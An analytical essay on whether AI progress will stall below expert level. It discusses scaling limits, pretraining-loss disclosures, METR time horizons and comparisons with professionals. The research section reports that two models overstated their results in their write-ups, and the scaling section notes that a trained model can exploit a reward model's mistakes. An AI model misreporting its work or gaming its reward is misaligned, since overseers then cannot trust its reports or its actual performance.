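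In November 2026, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which has a panel of experts assess the field every five years, published its third report. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel credits the main advances of the past five years to ever more computing power and data. The panel thinks that new, high-quality data is now running short and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel is therefore predicting a change of methods, which is not the same as a plateau.

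Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who sat on the panel, argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that size has become a worse and worse guide to how good a model is. For example, Falcon-180B, a model from September 2023 with 180 billion parameters, scores 112 on Epoch AI's capability index. Llama 3-8B, released seven months later with 8 billion parameters, scores 116. The margins of error overlap, but even a tie would be remarkable given the difference in size. Training the smaller model took only about a fifth of the computing power, even though it learned from about four times as much text.

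Hooker's argument is a reason to doubt that AI will level off, because it means that developers can get more ability out of the chips they already have. It is bad news, though, for a company whose only plan is to build bigger models.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more worrying argument in October 2025, using OpenAI's published charts to estimate how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with computing power. By his estimate, putting 10,000 times as much computing power into reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it spend 100 times as long on each answer. A developer would need about a million times as much to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next.

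OpenAI's own account is compatible with this. When OpenAI (2025) released o3, it reported that ten times as much training compute had still brought clear gains. Ord doesn't deny such gains, but argues that each one takes another tenfold increase in compute, which is cheap only at first. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by another 82%, and a third multiplies it by 5.5.

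Ord's estimate would be a strong reason to expect a slowdown if reinforcement learning were the only thing improving, but pretraining has also started to improve again. The estimate also rests on a few charts for early reasoning models, and better practice tasks or training methods could change the rate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about pretraining

By early 2025, many people thought pretraining had stalled. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote that growing evidence suggested it "may be hitting a wall". Outsiders couldn't check this because labs kept their pretraining losses secret.

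That changed on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare these losses and use them to set shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the data covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase that OpenAI had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

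GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732, as 机器之心 reports. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a 40% chance, and the unreleased model gives it 48%.

The sceptics were largely right about the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on perplexity than GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. OpenAI's models still improved in that time, nearly all of it through reasoning and training after pretraining, and pretraining then recovered.

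Anthropic published its pretraining losses two weeks after OpenAI did. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the exchange of data but saw drawbacks in using loss to decide when labs should hold back. The main drawback for forecasting is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index.

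| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Epoch AI's public scores for the first four models are all within two points of Anthropic's. Three versions of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, also had the same loss but different scores of 130, 133 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit.

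### How far to trust the recovery

The fall in OpenAI's loss may be partly a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss fell steeply because OpenAI was catching up, and the fall should soon slow.

Anthropic's figures help to test this, though they use different text and units, so only the shape of the curve can be compared. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. The loss of its unreleased models fell from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year. So Anthropic's progress also sped up, by a factor of about two and a half, and OpenAI's catching up can't explain that. The gap between two and a half and seven is roughly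 what one would expect if gw is partly right. But three months is a short time, and one unusually good model could account for much of Anthropic's change.

The measurements have other weaknesses. Mowshowitz says OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The test used little text, and Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

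Ability gains have not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss has. The best score on Epoch's public index rose by 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, hardly more than the average of 14 a year since the first reasoning models. Either lower loss takes time to turn into ability, or a given drop in loss now improves ability less than it used to.

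For expert work, the choice of test text matters most. A model that gets better at predicting OpenAI's code has improved at something closely related to a checkable task. It may also have improved at predicting legal advice, but these figures don't measure that. They do refute the claim that pretraining has stopped improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining never stopped improving and was only "boring" next to reinforcement learning. That account seems too generous for the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

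### How fast computing power can grow

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. They thought electricity and the supply of chips would be the tightest limits. An Epoch report in September 2025 again found that training runs could keep growing until 2030, if companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars and secured gigawatts of power.

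The computing power used for training can't keep growing at its recent pace for many more years. Suppose the computing power for the biggest run grows fourfold a year, and a dollar buys a third more computing each year. Spending then has to triple every year, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $243 billion in five years and $729 billion in six. Investors would want to see returns long before then.

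Local opposition could slow growth sooner. Constantin reports that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Companies may also slow down on purpose. That same month, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety. Pachocki has proposed that labs agree not to train models below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor them well enough. Such limits could hold AI below expert level in some field, but only while companies kept to them.

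Better algorithms can partly make up for slower growth in computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012. The table combines that rate with the factor of about 90 from the original scaling law to show how many years it would take to halve the reducible error.

| Growth in computing power per training run | If algorithms keep halving the cost every 8 months | If the halving time doubles to 16 months |
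|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| Twofold a year | 2.6 years | 3.7 years |
| None | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth if computing power stops growing, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found in 2025 that much of the past gain from better algorithms shows up only in large training runs. Even in the table's worst case, progress takes four to five times as long but doesn't stop.

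Parker Whitfill and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result in November 2025. In their model, better algorithms come from research that itself needs computing power, so time horizons grow in proportion to the growth in computing power. When they applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which that growth slows, AI reached a time horizon of one month, at 80% reliability, seven years later than it would on the simple trend. That is a long delay for an investor or a government, but AI still reaches the one-month horizon. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up research without more chips, and METR's later findings at Anthropic cast doubt on that.

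Computing power for single training runs doesn't seem to limit the best models at present. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ took less than five times as many. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since labs use enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

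### Would these limits stop AI below experts?

Nothing in the scaling law refers to human ability. Expert level could correspond to a loss that models passed last year or one they will never reach, and it could differ between cardiology and tax law. Limits on electricity and money aren't tied to human ability either. They determine how much training a company can do, but how good the resulting model is depends on algorithms, which keep improving. Rising costs are therefore good evidence that progress will slow, but weak evidence that it will stop at any particular level.

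A slowdown could still leave AI below experts for a long time. Epoch's index rose by 14 points a year at the frontier after reasoning models arrived, but by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 12.5-point rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 took ten months, and would have taken about two years at the slower rate. In a field where AI is far behind experts, the same slowdown could delay expert level by a decade.

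The limits are most likely to produce a lasting ceiling in fields where expertise is scarce. A rare disease may have only a few hundred specialists, who can write a limited amount. In the scaling law, the amount of data, D, is then nearly fixed for that subject, so the term B/D^b stops shrinking however large the model gets. Training on related subjects should help, because much of medicine carries over from one disease to another, but it can't supply what only those specialists have seen.

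Reinforcement learning has a similar problem wherever people have to judge the results. If a senior lawyer charges $200 an hour and takes half an hour to assess a legal opinion, a thousand assessments cost $100,000. If the model needs 10,000 times as many to improve substantially, as Ord's figures might suggest, lawyers would have to spend five million hours on them, at a cost of $1 billion for one kind of legal work. Cheaper chips won't solve this, because the expensive part is the lawyers' time. A program can check ten million proofs for a tiny fraction of that cost. Using a second model to predict the lawyers' preferences would be cheaper than paying lawyers for every assessment, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

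## How AI compares with experts today

Checking a legal opinion costs far more than checking a proof, which makes it harder both to train AI on legal work and to compare it with experts. Researchers can score AI against programmers cheaply and often, but to compare it with lawyers or scientists, they usually have to pay experts twice, once to do the work and again to judge it. So there is less evidence about work that is harder to check, and AI mostly does worse on that work too.

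### Mathematics

Mathematics has the highest human standard, because nobody who has tried a famous open problem has solved it, however much time and help they had. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 167 years after it was posed, as Williams reported. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified that proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

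AI and mathematicians don't compete on equal terms. Live Science reported that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the fluid-flow problem. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The result shows that a company with enough chips can outdo the whole profession on a particular problem, but not that one model can beat one mathematician in an afternoon.

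FrontierMath comes closer to that. Models have reached 94% on it, compared with a combined 35% for the human teams in 2025, but the teams had little time and saw only some of the questions.

Companies also tend to announce the problems their agents solve, so outsiders don't know how many others the same agents failed to solve. And a person had already posed each of these problems, so the results don't test whether AI can decide which questions are worth asking, which is a large part of what a good mathematician does.

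### Software

METR's time horizons are the best-known comparison with human programmers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they work. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to be as quick as they can. A program scores the results. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and runs each model six times on the task. It then fits a curve to the model's chance of success, p, on tasks that take a person t minutes:

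ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t.

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, which equals 2^(α/β). With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. The 80% horizon is 26 minutes, about a fifth as long.

METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

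At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate varies widely from task to task. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is about GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who has learned which tasks a model can do will find it much more reliable than 50% on those tasks, but running it again on the others won't help much.

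The people METR hires are skilled but new to each task. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and says that someone who already knows the project would be faster. In its 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained that code. A model with a long time horizon has therefore matched a good programmer who is new to the project, which is easier than matching someone who has worked on it for years.

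Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them fairly similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer, partly because models' vision is poor. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two hours for software and about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Code can pass a program's tests and still not be good enough for a colleague to accept. In August 2025 METR reported that a model from early that year had passed the tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of its changes were good enough to use as they stood. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) applies this stricter standard, grading a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison.

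How close Fable 5.2 is to an expert depends on how many of an expert's changes maintainers would merge, since they also turn down many changes from experienced programmers. If they would merge 60% of an expert's changes, Fable 5.2 is not far behind, but if they would merge 95%, its rate is only about half the expert's.

### How solid are the time horizons?

METR's trend has held up better under re-analysis than its figures for particular models. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's human times. Many of these times come from a handful of attempts, and METR's average leaves out the people who failed. None of the changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, but counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's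 times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only a little over four months.

The choice of tasks has made a bigger difference. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection.

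ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors. If METR did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and AI's progress has been faster than the chart suggests.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) asked whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve fitted to data from 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. On tasks left out of the fitting, their curve also predicted results better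 than the straight line did, by all twelve of their measures.

They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours the data covers, difficulty could rise slowly again or very steeply. Where it rises slowly, small improvements in models would make horizons shoot up. Where it rises steeply, horizons would barely grow even as models improved a lot, and people would probably announce a plateau.

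Outside software, the time a task takes a human may not be a good measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time poorly predicted whether AI succeeded. METR mentions a similar finding within software, from OpenAI. In one set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, had no correlation with AI's success rate.

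### Time horizons on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam says he thinks METR's charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff give to AI agents. For newer models, he had to extrapolate METR's time horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's capability index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon he derived from OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as the one he derived from Google's.

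The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

OpenAI published figures on AI agents' research work in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

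Part of Naam's gap comes from the extrapolation. METR never measured a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, and it wouldn't have trusted such a measurement made with its January tasks.

METR and OpenAI may also be measuring human time differently. METR uses the time a task takes someone new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, the same task could count as 5 to 18 times shorter, based on METR's experience with its own contractors.

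Some of the real tasks may also be impossible, which Naam lists among the objections to his argument. Suppose nobody could do 15% of them because, say, a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Since ln 16 is twice ln 4, the 80% horizon falls twice as many doublings below the 50% horizon. In the earlier example, with β = 0.6, the impossible tasks alone shorten it from a fifth of the 50% horizon to a twenty-fifth.

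Multiplied together, these two effects would shorten the horizon 25 to 90 times, enough to explain most or all of a 33-fold gap. Nobody has measured how large they are at OpenAI, but its figures suggest that the model fails mostly for reasons other than task length, such as vague requests or missing background. Its success rate falls only from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks.

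METR's figures may be correct for its own tasks, but Naam is right about how people use them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. But METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. An employer whose requests are vague and depend on years of background will get results closer to OpenAI's than to METR's.

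Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would stay about 18 months behind METR's but wouldn't level off. Naam says horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than that, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind the extrapolations between June and October.

Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks changed during the year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that staff were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. If people give better agents harder work, success rates can stay flat while the agents improve. The scoring for the September figures also has weaknesses, because OpenAI used an AI system to decide whether an agent had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken instead of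 timing anyone.

In the same data, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months in 2026.

### Forecasting

Forecasting world events takes judgment, but anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known. That makes forecasting a good test of whether AI can match experts' judgment on questions that can be scored objectively.

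The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

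Metaculus scores are logarithmic. For a yes-or-no question, the lead is

100 × [ln(professionals' probability) − ln(bots' probability)],

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome a probability 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% against 50%. With a lead of 0.26 points, the difference is about a quarter of one percent.

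In about a year, AI went from clearly worse than professional forecasters to level with them. But these professionals are experts in forecasting, not in the subjects of the questions, so the result doesn't show that AI understands interest rates as well as a central banker does. The questions also come already written, with a closing date, whereas an adviser often has to work out what the client should be worrying about.

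### Professional work

Three tests have compared AI with practising professionals and then repeated the comparison with newer models. In OpenAI's GDPval, AI and professionals each produce finished work such as a legal brief or a care plan. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on entire freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. HealthBench, also from OpenAI, tests answers to 5,000 medical conversations.

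| Test | The human side | Who judged the work | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations with 14 years' experience on average; tasks took about 7 hours on average | Experts in the same occupation, who didn't know which work was AI's | AI won or tied 48% of comparisons (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers on 240 real projects; half took more than 11 hours | People who decided whether a reasonable client would accept AI's work | 2.5% accepted (Manus, October 2025) | 3.75% accepted (Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025) |
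| HealthBench | Physicians who could edit AI's draft answers | An AI system applying criteria that physicians wrote | Physicians improved on drafts from September 2024 models | Physicians could not improve on drafts from April 2025 models |

GDPval counts ties in AI's favour, so an AI equal to the professionals would score above 50%. If the two sides were equally good and judges called a fifth of the comparisons ties, AI would win or tie 60% of the time. At 48%, AI was still somewhat behind. At 83%, it is ahead unless about two thirds or more of the comparisons were ties.

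AI outdoes professionals on GDPval but failed 96% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. One reason is that the Remote Labor Index scores predate every model released in 2026, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Its projects are also longer than GDPval's tasks, and many involve video, 3D models or architectural drawings. METR found that models do far worse at visual work. GDPval tasks also come with a complete brief and all the necessary files, and they never require the AI to talk to a client.

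The small rise on the Remote Labor Index, from 6 accepted projects to 9, could easily be chance.

Physicians' results depend heavily on what they are allowed to use. In 2025 Microsoft tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, and it diagnosed up to 85.5% of them correctly. Physicians with 5 to 20 years of experience got 20% right on a subset of the cases, but Microsoft didn't let them search the web, consult books or ask a colleague. A general practitioner would normally do all of that, or refer the patient to a specialist. In April 2026 OpenAI ran a tougher test, using a version of HealthBench based on clinicians' own questions. Physicians in the relevant speciality could search the web and take as long as they wanted, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 with its clinical tools still outscored them.

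These are written answers, though, and the criteria tend to reward completeness, which models excel at. A physician at the bedside has to decide what to ask and notice what the patient leaves out. OpenAI also sells the models that did well on its own tests, which is a reason for others to repeat those tests.

### Research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a method for training models. It chose models that had not seen a recent method devised by human researchers, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol found a method with 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

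The human standard in this test is high because Epoch chose a method that had worked. Most researchers have never invented a method that good, and an average researcher might also have scored close to zero. But it is the right standard for judging whether AI can do what the best specialists do.

Anyone can measure how much a training method helps, yet AI did badly on this test, so the difficulty of checking results can't be the only thing that holds it back. Finding a good idea to try seems to be a separate problem.

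In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves and their code ran, but the original researchers rejected both results because of the quality of the research. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate.

METR has seen the same pattern. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. By September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another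 September model, Claude Opus 5.5, describes it as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

METR's November update included two tasks that depend almost entirely on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

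These two statements seem to conflict, but they could both be true. A design can meet a minimum standard and still be useless to a specialist, just as a journal can reject a paper that contains no mistakes. On that reading, the rating means that the best designs were barely acceptable, not that they were as good as the ones METR's researchers produce.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. METR (2026) uses a conceptual reasoning dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety.

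Tests like this can show that AI is worse than people at judging arguments, but they can't easily show that it has become better. The answer key consists of people's ratings, so a model that spots a flaw the raters missed will lose marks for it.

### Is the gap on judgment tasks closing?

In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd argues that sceptics confuse AI's being worse at a task with its not improving at it. He says that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and that it's difficult to find any kind of task on which it isn't improving quickly. He allows that AI might be improving more slowly at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

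He is right about the confusion, but only repeated measurements of the same task, scored in the same way, can show whether AI is catching up. Much of the evidence on judgment tasks fails this requirement:

- Epoch AI also tried two newer models on its invention task, and they did better, but they already knew about the human method.
- OpenAI's success rates on staff requests rose between January and July, but the mix of requests was changing.
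- Kirgis and colleagues have run their comparison once.

GDPval is the best evidence that the gap is closing. It used expert judges throughout, and AI went from slightly behind the professionals (48%) to well ahead of them (83%) in six months. That gain is too large to dismiss, although part of it may come from developers tuning their models to a well-known test, and part from better formatting, which judges notice. The forecasting results also suggest the gap is closing, and they are harder to attribute to presentation because a bot's writing style has no effect on its score.

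But in both cases, someone else has already defined the task. The professionals' brief is complete, and the forecasting question has a date and a definition. In research, AI failed largely because it chose badly what to try, measure or believe. So the gap could be closing quickly for well-defined work that experts judge, but slowly or not at all for the decisions that come before it.

METR's test-design task is the only repeated measurement here that includes such decisions. Newsroom America reports that models were "clearly below the bar" a year before they reached "borderline above" it. This progress is evidence against the view that AI's judgment has stopped improving. But two verbal ratings can't establish a rate of improvement, and the step from barely acceptable to as good as a specialist may be much larger than the last one. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update,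 expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

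## What AI below expert level would still change

If AI never improved again, firms, schools and hospitals would still spend years putting today's models to use. The journalist Kelsey Piper made this argument in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published in Vox in late 2024, when news reports suggested that bigger models were bringing smaller gains. She thought existing AI was "sufficient for large-scale disruptive changes" even if nobody ever trained a larger model. It could already do a lot of commercially valuable work, and companies had not yet worked out many of its uses.

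Nobody can test Piper's claim directly, because labs went on training better models. But the claim is stronger now, since models that stopped improving in December 2026 would be much more capable than the ones she was writing about. She didn't say how soon AI would transform the world, but she thought it might take decades, as the internet did.

### Why new abilities take years to matter

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the delay. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, which the essay calls innovation. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, which may require new laws and new ways of organising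 work.

For a World Bank talk, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. Each stage has its own measure and its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product-building | An AI code editor | Trials with users | Models can do a task but not reliably |
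| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

If what models can do levelled off, the first row would stop, but the other three could continue for decades, as they did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power at first, and its benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. The benefits came once owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Electric motors also improved over those decades, so the example doesn't prove that an unchanging technology can have the same effect.

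Some later changes depend on further invention. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could put them on harder roads only after they had proved safe on easier ones. A product that needs a model to be right 99.9% of the time may never appear if models stay at 98%. So AI would still change a great deal after a plateau, but less than if it kept improving.

### How soon?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. By "normal" they mean something like electricity, so they aren't predicting a small effect. Piper is less definite about the speed. She noted that many people close to the technology expected an unrecognisable world within a few years, and she didn't rule it out.

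A Carnegie Endowment chart of the debate over AI and jobs groups people by when they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu, are among those who expect this to take more than ten years. Others, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, expect it within five to ten years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. The two sides disagree even about how fast it is spreading now. The guide cites a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The guide also says that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release,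 although hundreds of millions of people had access to them.

If AI levels off below expert level, slow diffusion becomes more likely. AI that could do everything a good employee does might learn a firm's systems by itself and start work within days. With weaker AI, people have to decide which tasks to hand over, write the instructions and rebuild the workflow around what the AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and a plateau would mean that it hadn't learned to do so.

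### When cheap, imperfect work pays

Why would anyone use AI that is worse than an expert? Take a task that costs 100 when a person does it. AI produces an attempt for 1, and a reviewer checks it for 10. The reviewer accepts 70% of attempts, and a person does the rest from scratch. The expected cost is

1 + 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 41.

AI fails almost a third of the time here and still cuts the cost by 59%. In general, if *a* is the cost of an attempt, *r* the cost of review, *h* the cost of a person's work and *p* the share of attempts that pass, then AI saves money whenever

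*p* > (*a* + *r*) / *h*.

With these numbers, *p* only has to exceed 11%, so AI that failed seven times out of eight would still be worth using, though only just.

Much of the saving in this example depends on the low cost of review. Checking a legal opinion properly might take half as long as writing one. If review costs 50 instead of 10, the expected cost rises to 81, and if review costs 69, the saving disappears. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve every AI output greatly reduces the benefits of automation. They expect that either reviewers will end up approving outputs without properly checking them, or firms that review everything will lose out to less careful ones.

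The example also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they miss some, each missed error adds its own cost:

| Share of all tasks with a missed error | Cost if each error costs 100 | Cost if each error costs 1,000 | Cost if each error costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 51 | 141 |
| 5% | 46 | 91 | 541 |
| 10% | 51 | 141 | 1,041 |

Suppose a person charges 100 for a task, and using AI instead saves 59 before counting the errors nobody catches. If 5% of tasks contain a missed error, the saving disappears once an error costs 1,180, or about 12 times the price of the task. A mistake in a product description rarely costs that much, but a wrong drug dose can cost far more.

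People make mistakes too, so only the errors AI adds should count against it. If a person working alone gets 2% of tasks wrong, the break-even point rises to about 1,640.

Reviewers are most likely to miss errors when a system looked good in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the health-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. A hospital that trusted the test results would have misjudged how reliable the tool was for its own patients. One of the tool's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which meant someone had already spotted the problem.

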